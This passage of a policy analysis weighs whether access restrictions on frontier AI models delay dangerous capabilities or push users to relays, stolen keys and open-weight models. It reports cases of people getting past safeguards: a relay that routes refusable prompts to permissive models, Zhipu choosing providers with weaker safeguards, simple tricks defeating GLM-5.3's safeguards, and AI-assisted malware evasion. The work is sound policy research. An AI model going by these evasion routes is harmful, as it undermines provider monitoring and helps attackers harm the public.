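| Zhipu | 150 million | Training courses |
| Tencent | 100 million | New users only, until the end of July |

These offers were large enough for a trial but too small to subsidize an app for long. An app that handled 10,000 requests a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would use up Alibaba's tokens in just over two days and Zhipu's in 15 days.

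The offers show that Chinese companies expected OpenAI's customers to switch, but not how many did. Industry insiders told the state-run Global Times that most companies would suffer little and would either move to a Chinese model or buy OpenAI's services through Microsoft or another provider outside China. A company that moved to Microsoft would keep using the same model on a service that can still monitor its requests, so it wouldn't count towards the diversion ratio.

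When Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies abroad in September 2025, those companies had better substitutes than OpenAI's customers had when they were blocked in 2024, because DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 were already available to download. The companies could also get around the block more easily, because a subsidiary in Singapore has a local address and bank card and needs only to hide who owns it. No one seems to have published a count of the developers who switched after either block.

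The Chinese government also pushed people towards domestic models. As Bao and colleagues note, it placed its own restrictions on ChatGPT, and in 2023 it told big technology companies not to offer ChatGPT services. Some of the move to Chinese models would therefore have happened even if OpenAI had accepted Chinese customers.

Restrictions can also make Chinese models more attractive outside China. Six days after the US government's June 2026 order took Fable 5 offline, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *Anthropic's retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Chinese labs could now advertise their models as more reliable as well as cheaper. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Anthropic or the US government decides.

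### American companies that switched without a ban

Many American companies had adopted Chinese models even though they had access to Claude and ChatGPT. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China investigated this trend. Their Republican chairs published a report in November that uses three companies as examples.

Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a model from Moonshot.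 The public learned this only when an independent developer recognised the underlying model, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

The chairs attribute the trend to low cost, freedom to customise, and performance close to the frontier. They want the government to support American open-weight models, so they have a reason to emphasise demand for Chinese ones. But the best American open-weight model ranked tenth in the independent ranking they consulted, behind six Chinese models, so a company that wanted to download and adapt a strong model had good reason to choose a Chinese one.

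Nobody knows how common this is. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid Chinese developers nothing, so sales figures don't capture their use of Chinese models. Those models accounted for 41% of a year's downloads from the leading open-model site, but a download might be a brief experiment or the start of a service for millions of people. DoorDash estimated that it could replace most of the models almost immediately, but that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take six months.

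A Chinese developer who uses Qwen may likewise have chosen it for its price, so counting every such developer as driven away from Claude by the ban would exaggerate the ban's effect. Comparing Chinese companies with similar ones in a country without a ban would help. Suppose 70% of software companies in China relied mainly on Chinese models and 40% of those in India did. Access restrictions could then explain at most about 30 of China's 70 percentage points, and probably less, because Chinese companies also have to follow Beijing's rules and may want a model that works well in Chinese.

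### How many stopped, rerouted or switched?

A rough estimate is possible only for Chinese scientists in 2023. About one in five Chinese preprints showed signs of ChatGPT in August of that year, after adjusting for false alarms. Few of these scientists had a legal alternative, so almost all of them must have got around the restrictions, perhaps through a borrowed account or a relay.

As a rough estimate, the ban probably stopped fewer than half of the Chinese scientists who wanted to use ChatGPT. If it had stopped half, then without it about 40% of Chinese preprints would have shown signs of ChatGPT, compared with less than 10% in countries with legal access after the same correction for false alarms. A rate that high seems unlikely, even for people writing in a foreign language. But the ban could easily have stopped a fifth of them, which would put unrestricted use at a more believable 25%.

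A diversion ratio above 50% exceeds the 40% break-even point in the earlier example. The ban may still have done no harm, because a scientist who asks ChatGPT to polish an abstract is harmless on any channel. The ratio also doesn't measure what malicious users would do, or how many people would get past a photo ID check.

For Italy, public data can't separate the people who gave up from those who rerouted or switched. Outsiders also don't know what share of users switched after the 2024 block, but the companies involved could work it out. OpenAI knows which accounts it blocked. Baidu promised to match new customers' OpenAI usage with free tokens, so it presumably asked them to prove how much they had used. Its records would show how many developers accepted the offer and how heavily they had relied on OpenAI, although some may have taken the tokens and kept using OpenAI through a relay.

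## How long do restrictions hold a capability back?

A restriction that many people get around can still be useful if it delays the day when anyone can download an equally capable model. Supporters mostly claim that restrictions provide this delay, called the diffusion lag. Several groups have tried to measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, and most of their 2026 estimates fall between four and eight months.

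### How researchers measure the lag

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability from the research group Epoch AI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson identified the best open-weight model available and the most recent date on which the best closed model was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

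Their test favours the open models, because they rescored every model many times on random samples of the benchmark results and counted an open model as level if it won just 5% of these comparisons. When they required it to have the higher score, the lag grew to six months. The size of the gap also suggests a longer lag. Open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

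The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability in particular for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July. Researchers gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The researchers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

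AISI therefore puts the lag in hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. It is less confident in the network result, because it has only a few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's ability from the tasks it solves and their difficulty, then looks for older American models with similar estimates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, made by Zhipu (called Z.ai outside China), matched a six-month-old American model in general ability and a four-month-old one in hacking. Lee and Barry (2026) used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* and found a somewhat longer lag for GLM-5.2's successor,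 GLM-5.3.

| Source | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | Best available each day, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

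The estimates differ partly because of their methods. AISI compares release dates, which gives the gap on the day an open model comes out, when the gap is smallest. Edwards and Emberson average the gap over every day, including the weeks when closed models have moved ahead and no new open model has appeared.

The choice of test matters more. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares results on 17 benchmarks. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the longer figure is probably a better guide to how an open model would do on an unfamiliar network. For the same reason, Edwards and Emberson suspect that their estimate is too short. They add that companies sometimes hold back their best models, which a comparison of released models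 will miss.

A lag of a few months can mean a large gap in ability. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February that the length of hacking task a frontier model can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead, 2.8 times as long. Newer models have beaten that trend, so the same lag now means a bigger gap.

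### How long did Mythos stay ahead?

Anthropic's Mythos models are the best test of a tight restriction. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and considered it the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (working attacks on software flaws) from start to finish without human help. It offered the model only to the Glasswing partners.

Anthropic has reported no misuse of Mythos by outsiders or partners, but it can report only what its investigators notice, and they might miss a partner's employee lending someone a login. In any case, other developers were catching up, so people soon no longer needed to break into Mythos to get similar abilities.

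The first was OpenAI, which released GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April. CAISI later tested it alongside Mythos Preview and two other models.

| Model | Building exploits (ExploitBench) | Hacking puzzles (CTF-Archive) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |

GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on the puzzles but clearly worse at building exploits. CAISI ran these tests with the closed models' outer safeguards, such as classifiers, switched off. Within weeks, a model with much of Mythos Preview's ability was on public sale, but ordinary customers could not use all of that ability because GPT-5.5's safeguards were on for them.

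As early as June, security researchers said that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 equalled Mythos in some bug-finding scenarios, according to *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal story. That may be true, but CAISI's scores show that GLM-5.2 was far behind at turning a bug into an attack. Andrew Strait, an AISI official, was more cautious that month. He said open models might be only five to seven months behind and could soon have abilities like those of Mythos, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

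Zhipu's GLM-5.3 arrived in mid-August. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On ExploitBench, it trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but beat the other models Zhipu tested. Zhipu gave the model to selected security partners first and published the weights two weeks later.

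In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, conceded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived." They used simple tricks to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic has an interest in making a Chinese rival look dangerous, but it gains little by admitting that someone has matched its restricted model. Epoch's independent measurements roughly agree. In late October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open model was level with the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, in March or April.

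By Anthropic's own account, Mythos Preview's lead over models that anyone could download lasted between four and five months. The next version, Mythos 5, kept its lead for about five months. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's model matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. Neither model could complete the hardest network, so a difference between them might still show up on harder attacks.

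### Why is there so little reported misuse of the strongest models?

Anthropic's September report covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The people involved used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Except for one distillation case, none involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. Anthropic attributes this to safeguards that greatly reduce those models' ability to carry out harmful hacking tasks.

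The safeguards may well have helped, but the public could also use Fable for only about nine of the roughly 39 weeks that the report covers, because it was released in June and then suspended. If Anthropic had described 32 cases spread evenly over the whole period, about eight would have fallen in the weeks when Fable was available. If Fable handled a quarter of all Claude use and was no harder to misuse than the other models, there would still be a 10% chance that none of the eight involved it.

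Anthropic also chose cases because they were notable or novel, and says they are not typical. Calculating a misuse rate for each model would require the number of cases on that model and the number of requests it handled, and Anthropic has published neither figure by model. Even a rate of zero would be unsurprising for Mythos, since a few hundred vetted organisations had far less reason than the general public to attack anyone.

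The same report suggests that many attackers didn't need the strongest model. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used older Claude models to check whether security products had detected its malware and to rewrite the malware until they no longer detected it. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another part of that operation, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours. Restricting Mythos could not have prevented these attacks, because Opus was already good enough for them.

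Methods of attacking with AI spread, just as models do. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had got AI to carry out most of an attack by itself. By August 2026, Anthropic had seen the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that organises a model's work in this way, so a restriction on the newest model delays only the attacks that older models can't carry out.

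### Zhipu gives up on Fable

The one exception in Anthropic's report is the best evidence so far that a restriction can stop a determined, well-funded organisation. Zhipu wanted to make GLM-5.3 better at hacking before releasing it. Its researchers used public records of software vulnerabilities to write capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They needed a strong model to solve the challenges so they could train GLM on the solutions.

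Zhipu tried Fable first. Anthropic says that Fable's safeguards spoiled the results so badly that Zhipu eventually gave up on the model. Its employees then had another American company's top model solve the challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. According to Anthropic, they switched "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker."

The restriction on Fable's hacking abilities therefore held, even though the country ban had already failed, since Zhipu was reaching Claude through fraudulent accounts. Screening requests and answers stopped Zhipu from getting those abilities, and such screening works the same way whether or not Anthropic knows who the customer is. This was a narrower success than keeping Zhipu out, but it covered the abilities that Anthropic most wanted to protect.

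It was also a clear case of displacement. When Fable refused to help with the project, Zhipu looked for the provider with the weakest safeguards among those with good enough models. One of the two models it chose was Anthropic's own. GLM-5.3 came out soon afterwards and, by Zhipu's figures, beat Fable on CyberGym.

For a laboratory that can switch so easily, the delay depends on the best model that remains poorly protected. Suppose Fable is six months ahead of the best open-weight model, but a rival's equally strong model has weaker safeguards. Fable's safeguards would then delay the laboratory only by the time it wasted on Fable, perhaps a few weeks. If the best poorly protected model were four months behind Fable, the laboratory would at least have to start with a weaker teacher. Each company's restrictions therefore cause a longer delay when other companies have them too.

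We know about Zhipu's decision only from Anthropic, which has not named the other company or published the messages behind its account of Zhipu's motives. Anthropic benefits from a story in which a rival's safeguards are worse than Fable's. But the story is more believable because it also embarrasses Anthropic, which was still selling Opus 4.6 with safeguards that Zhipu considered weak. Nobody outside Zhipu can say how much better GLM-5.3 would have been with Fable's help.

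### How much of the lag comes from access rules?

A lag of four to seven months doesn't mean that access rules delayed anyone by that long. Chinese laboratories would probably trail American ones even if Anthropic accepted them as customers, because they have much less computing power. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. American export controls on chips explain part of that difference. If the government lifted only those controls, the lag might shrink, and anyone using it to measure access restrictions would wrongly conclude that the restrictions had stopped working.

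Talent can shorten the lag in the same way. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) describes Zhipu's GLM-5.3 as a small model that matches the leading public American ones, and gives as the simplest explanation that Zhipu is very good at its work. The model has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Developers also decide when to release open weights and how strong a model to release. In August 2025, OpenAI released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, two days before GPT-5. It scored about 141 on Epoch's index, and GPT-5 scored 150. That 9-point gap is larger than the average gap between open and closed models in early 2026, even though no access rule kept OpenAI from using its own technology. Zhipu also chose to wait two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts that wait with the lasting registration rules that OpenAI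 and Anthropic apply to their most capable hacking models.

Since April 2026, American companies have restricted access to hacking abilities much more tightly than to most others. If this were slowing the spread of hacking ability, open models should be further behind in hacking than in everything else. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in hacking, six to seven months, but its *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months in working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs, a skill nobody restricts.

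Chinese laboratories surely work harder on hacking and coding than on furniture, which could hide a real effect in this comparison. GLM-5.2 also came out only about two months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, too soon for much of an effect to appear. Still, if the restrictions had added six months to the lag in hacking, some sign of it should be visible by now.

Changes in the lag over time don't help much to isolate the effect of restrictions either. While companies were tightening their rules, AISI's estimate of the lag in hacking fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Over roughly the same period, Epoch's estimate for general ability rose from three months to four. Faster progress at the frontier, better training methods or more chips in China could each change these estimates as much as any access rule.

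The total lag sets a rough ceiling on the delay that access rules could cause. Suppose that a laboratory with full access to Claude would still need two months to train and test a model that could match it. Access rules could then account for at most two to five months of a four-to-seven-month lag, and chips and the developer's own choices would account for part of that. The best guess for the delay from access rules alone is therefore weeks or a few months, well below the total lag.

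### What the delay is worth

Even a few months' delay would be valuable, provided defenders used the time. Restricting Mythos Preview gave its partners time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. But after a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, publish it and get it onto people's devices.

Suppose the partners find 10,000 flaws, and the restriction gives them five months before an equivalent open model appears. If fixes for 1,800 flaws reach users each month, 9,000 will be fixed in time and 1,000 will remain. If fixes for only 400 reach users each month, 8,000 will remain after the same five months.

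The last step has become more urgent. Developers of open-source software often publish corrected code before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the correction to find the flaw. In a controlled test described in *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026), GLM-5.3 did this with Firefox and built working attacks on six releases of the browser for roughly $1,000 each. With models like this available, a published fix that goes unused for weeks can help attackers more than it helps users.

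By late October, about two months after Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, the head start from Mythos Preview had already ended, and the work of fixing software was clearly unfinished. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a flood of critical vulnerability reports that people called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal story about overstretched emergency responders. Lambert thinks the strain suggests the system is working, because more people and money are going into fixing software. But he expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

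Attacks can also become cheaper once an open-weight model catches up. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid an average of $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2. An attacker who waited for an open-weight equivalent may therefore be able to try more than twice as many targets for the same money.

Defenders get a new head start with each new model, as long as the developer restricts it and the lag holds. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so if the lag stays at about five months, an open-weight model would match it around April 2027. A power company could plan its repairs around that date, but the forecast is based on two earlier Mythos models and could easily be wrong by several months.

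A head start also helps only the people who can use it. The Glasswing partners' repairs protect everyone who runs their software, but small companies with their own code had no access to Mythos Preview, and the safeguards on public models often block legitimate security work. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers. For many small companies, it was the first model this strong that they could freely use to test their own systems, but it became available to attackers on the same day.

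## What does monitoring lose when users reroute?

A restriction that delays a dangerous ability by several months can still do harm if the people it shuts out carry on where the developer can't see them. How much monitoring loses depends on what it was achieving before they left. A developer can refuse a harmful request, close the account later, and use what it has seen to warn victims and other companies. Relays, stolen keys and open-weight models each weaken these defences differently.

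### What monitoring catches, and how late

OpenAI disrupted more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's September 2026 report describes operations ranging from Russian espionage to fake dating apps. Neither company can say how many operations it missed, so these cases show that monitoring can catch misuse but not how often it does.

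Monitoring sometimes catches misuse early. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but Anthropic removed its account before the sites had attracted many real readers. An AI company can see people preparing such a campaign, whereas a social media company usually notices it once the posts are circulating.

Other operations got much further. In April 2026, a Chinese app studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception. In northern Yemen, a weapons cell used Claude to write guidance software and then test-fired a rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why.

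| Operation that Anthropic banned | How far it got first | What continued afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's tool for profiling social media users in Iran and the Gulf | Pilot stage, with no sign of use on real targets | Nothing reported |
| Weapons cell in Yemen | One failed rocket test | An offline simulation toolkit |
| Consultant working for Mali's state intelligence service | A surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards | The platform, which runs on local AI models |
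| Platform serving virologists in unsupported countries | Dozens of researchers as customers | Access, which it regained within days |

A ban stops a user from getting Claude's help with the next version of a tool, but the user keeps the version that already works. The delay before a ban therefore matters a great deal, but companies rarely publish it. On 30 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July, so OpenAI took between a few days and almost three months to stop it.

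AI companies also depend on outsiders to point them to abuse. OpenAI started investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Anthropic found a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic through a tip from investigators who track the Wagner mercenary group.

Monitoring can expose a harmful operation even when the model contributes little to the harm. In October 2026, OpenAI banned Russian accounts linked to a fake think tank in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know they worked for Russians. OpenAI rated the operation's reach at five on a six-point scale, the highest of any it had disrupted. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them producing campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian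 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Closing the accounts probably did little to slow the campaign, but the reports allowed OpenAI to expose it. If the operators had written them with a local model, the campaign would have been no more harmful, but OpenAI might never have learned of it.

### Relays: the text arrives without the person

When a relay actually forwards requests to the model, the provider can still screen their content. Anthropic found that one relay customer had used Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Anthropic's classifiers allowed the work because it focused on weakening a virus, and they would presumably have allowed it from a direct customer too. But in a case this ambiguous, a provider would want to know who the user is, and the account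 details described only the relay.

If Qian is right that suppliers replace lost accounts within hours, bans achieve much less. Relays also weaken tools such as Clio, Anthropic's system for finding patterns across many conversations. Clio once helped expose a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, because their prompts had a similar structure. If an attack were split across several relay accounts, the pattern would be much harder to detect.

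Some state-linked groups run relays themselves. One China-linked group that has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia used free relay software to pool its Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). Another group tried a script that registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them, which gave it a way to keep working when a provider banned some accounts. Such groups would be hard to stop even if every commercial relay closed.

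The virologists' platform is the best evidence for Qian's argument. In May 2026, Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that disguised its users' location and sent their requests through a service that keeps no record of the text. The request that exposed the platform had apparently reached Claude by another route. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the relay networks, but the operator was back within days.

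The operator then changed the software to send prompts Claude would refuse to more permissive models. An automated test failed if any of these prompts reached Claude. This hid the requests that Anthropic most wanted to see. Meanwhile, Claude helped edit material from the chikungunya project that now described the changes to the virus as losses of function. Screening had stopped the original request, but the research continued after the ban, and Claude still contributed to it.

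However, Anthropic has tied relay traffic to named companies with what it calls high confidence. It identified Moonshot even though the company used 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. To make Claude write out its reasoning, Alibaba added the same instruction to its requests. These cases show that relays can't reliably hide a large laboratory, because millions of similar requests form a pattern however many accounts send them. The cases are much weaker evidence about the lone terrorist whom Qian worries about, who could ask 20 unrelated questions without creating such a pattern.

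Users can also give themselves away in what they type. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how an investigation into a romance scam in Cambodia found a person who had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and listed their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI would still have received that text if it had come through a relay. But a provider can use such slips only if it keeps the text and someone has a reason to read it.

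### Stolen keys: misuse under a customer's name

The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys from several victims and moved their attacks onto the stolen keys. They used one company's key for about three weeks, attacking the French retail chain, probing a digital identity platform, and continuing an attack on a nonprofit.

A French-speaking, politically motivated hacker lasted even longer, using only stolen keys to attack European political parties, media and think tanks for a month in spring 2026. According to Anthropic, the hacker wrote a program that searched publicly shared software for keys, tested them and switched between them, so that the attacks blended in with the key owners' normal traffic. The hacker broke into at least 14 of 42 targets and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from one campaign-management platform alone.

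Some people using their own accounts have gone weeks without a ban. One researcher in an unsupported country exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on bird flu. Stolen keys may therefore not delay detection much. They do weaken the response, because cancelling a stolen key cuts off its owner, while the thief can switch to another.

Stolen keys could also give thieves access to models that developers reserve for approved users. A Russian-speaking criminal operation tricked an AI vendor's testing system into revealing its keys for several providers. It then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic says every attempt failed. If one had succeeded, the thieves would have gained the access of an organisation that Anthropic already trusted.

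### Open-weight and distilled models: no view at all

Developers can't see how people use downloaded models, so most of what we know about misuse of these models comes from people who also use a monitored service. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

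The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and said teams in one province had experimented with the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, and it doesn't know which tools the Takaichi campaign used. The refusal evidently didn't stop the campaign, but few people saw the results. The most-viewed meme OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views, and the user reported social media companies had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. OpenAI learned all this only because the user came back to have the reports edited.

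Other groups have built unmonitored models into their own systems. Anthropic describes a Chinese defence researcher who used Claude to write software for jamming radars and suppressing air defences, then connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the researcher from Claude but could not cut off access to the other model. A small team in Russia designed attack drones that carry a language model to choose whether to attack, observe or return. The team had got as far as simulations and tests on real circuit boards. If such drones fly, no AI company will be able to monitor the model's decisions.

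Investigators can sometimes recognise AI use from the finished attack, without seeing any prompts. Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to exploit a previously unknown flaw that let them bypass two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool. The attack code had textbook formatting and an invented severity score, so Google concluded that an AI model had helped to write it. Google doesn't think the model was Gemini, but it could have been another company's monitored model or one that the criminals ran themselves. Google warned the tool's developer and may have prevented a mass attack.

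People who lack the hardware to run a large model can look for someone else's unprotected server. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that seemed to offer free use of language models. In four weeks they received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses. Most requests only checked what was available, but 630 addresses tried to use a model without permission. Only about 30 tried to override a model's safeguards or extract its hidden instructions. The others weren't necessarily harmless, because it takes little effort to get many open-weight models to comply with harmful requests. According to Techzine, an earlier set of decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign whose operators made money from the access they found.

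### Do banned users move to these models?

No published study has tracked where banned users go, and the known cases differ. The virologists' platform sent refused prompts to a competitor's model. The bird flu researcher stayed with Claude but used two of its weakest models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked this kind of work. Anthropic judged that the help these models gave was mostly clerical. The safeguards pushed this user towards weaker models that Anthropic could still monitor, which is about the best outcome a provider could hope for when users reroute.

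Others return to the same company or turn up at another one. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a Russian influence operation had returned to ChatGPT and was using it to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models. When OpenAI noticed a Kenyan operation returning to its service, it alerted Anthropic, which found the operation on Claude too. Companies that share information this way can recover some of the visibility each loses when a user leaves.

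Country bans don't drive every malicious user to an unmonitored local model, even when one is easily available. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups in China that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT and produce posts criticising American technology policy. Chinese open-weight models could surely have written their short comments about electricity prices. The report calls the choice of ChatGPT ironic and says OpenAI doesn't know the reason for it.

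However, these cases are seriously biased, because they include only users who kept coming back to services that someone monitors. An operator who switched entirely to Qwen would not appear in any of the companies' reports, so we can't use the reports to estimate what share of banned users made that switch.

### When hidden users appeared on Claude

In 2026, Moonshot and DeepSeek moved some users into a monitored channel by secretly forwarding their requests to Claude. DeepSeek looked for customers who used coding tools such as Claude Code and sent some of their requests to Opus. Anthropic could therefore see the work of people who had chosen a Chinese model and had no reason to think an American company could read it.

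One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, including some outside military sites, to find out whether the person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek forwarded requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city's police. Their tool used national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records. Another DeepSeek user exposed working passwords for a database belonging to a Russian agency associated with the defence ministry.

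Anthropic would normally have seen none of this. The cases suggest that state agencies already use Chinese models for work that Anthropic prohibits. They don't show how common such work is, because Anthropic picked a few striking examples from a very large number of requests, and DeepSeek's selection favoured programmers. The conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi fed into Claude contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people, most of whom had probably done nothing wrong. Many had come through routing services popular in Europe and the United States.

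The forwarding also let the suspected military user get help from Claude, which Anthropic's country ban was supposed to prevent. Moonshot and DeepSeek now have good reason to stop forwarding, because Anthropic has caught them and because they exposed Chinese state data to an American company. If they do stop, Anthropic will again be unable to see these users.

### Who else is watching?

Relay operators are in a better position to monitor their customers than Anthropic is. They handle the full text of every request, and the latest version of the most popular relay software can bill each user separately and audit prompts, as Markovic reports. An operator who takes payment through WeChat could often connect a dangerous request to a real person. But reporting customers would be bad for business, and operators have more to gain from selling the conversations. There seems to be no public example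 of an operator reporting a customer.

Security companies see much less. Team Cymru couldn't read the relay traffic it measured, but it gave the relays' addresses to the affected AI companies, which can now treat requests from those addresses with more suspicion. Google Threat Intelligence Group recommends that providers use this kind of network data. These data can help providers recognise a relay, but not identify the person behind a request.

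Chainalysis can trace payments to relays that accept cryptocurrency, but it can't see what the buyers do with the model. Lenhard's company could read the requests sent to its decoy servers, and uses them to improve the fraud detection it sells. Both companies learn things that can help AI providers, but neither can refuse a request sent to Claude through a relay.

For some harms, other organisations can do part of the provider's job. Influence campaigns have to publish their posts, so social media companies have a chance to remove them, as they did with the accounts attacking Takaichi. Banks can notice fraud, and software companies can fix a flaw once they see an attack. Biological research in a private laboratory may give outsiders no such warning. Losing sight of a virologist could therefore do much more harm than losing sight of a propagandist, even if both use the same relay.

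### How much worse is each channel?

No company has published enough to calculate h_m/h_u, the break-even diversion ratio, but an example can show how it differs between channels. Suppose a user with no monitoring causes 1 unit of harm. On the developer's own service, screening prevents 40% of this harm, and bans and warnings prevent half of the rest, leaving 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 units. Assume bans work much less well against relays and slightly better against stolen keys, because a key's owner may notice the bill and cancel the key.

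| Where the user goes | Prevented by screening | Prevented by bans, from the rest | Harm per user | Break-even diversion ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | 40% | 10% | 0.54 | 56% |
| Stolen key | 40% | 20% | 0.48 | 63% |
| Equally capable open-weight model | None | None | 1.00 | 30% |
| Open-weight model that is half as useful | None | None | 0.50 | 60% |

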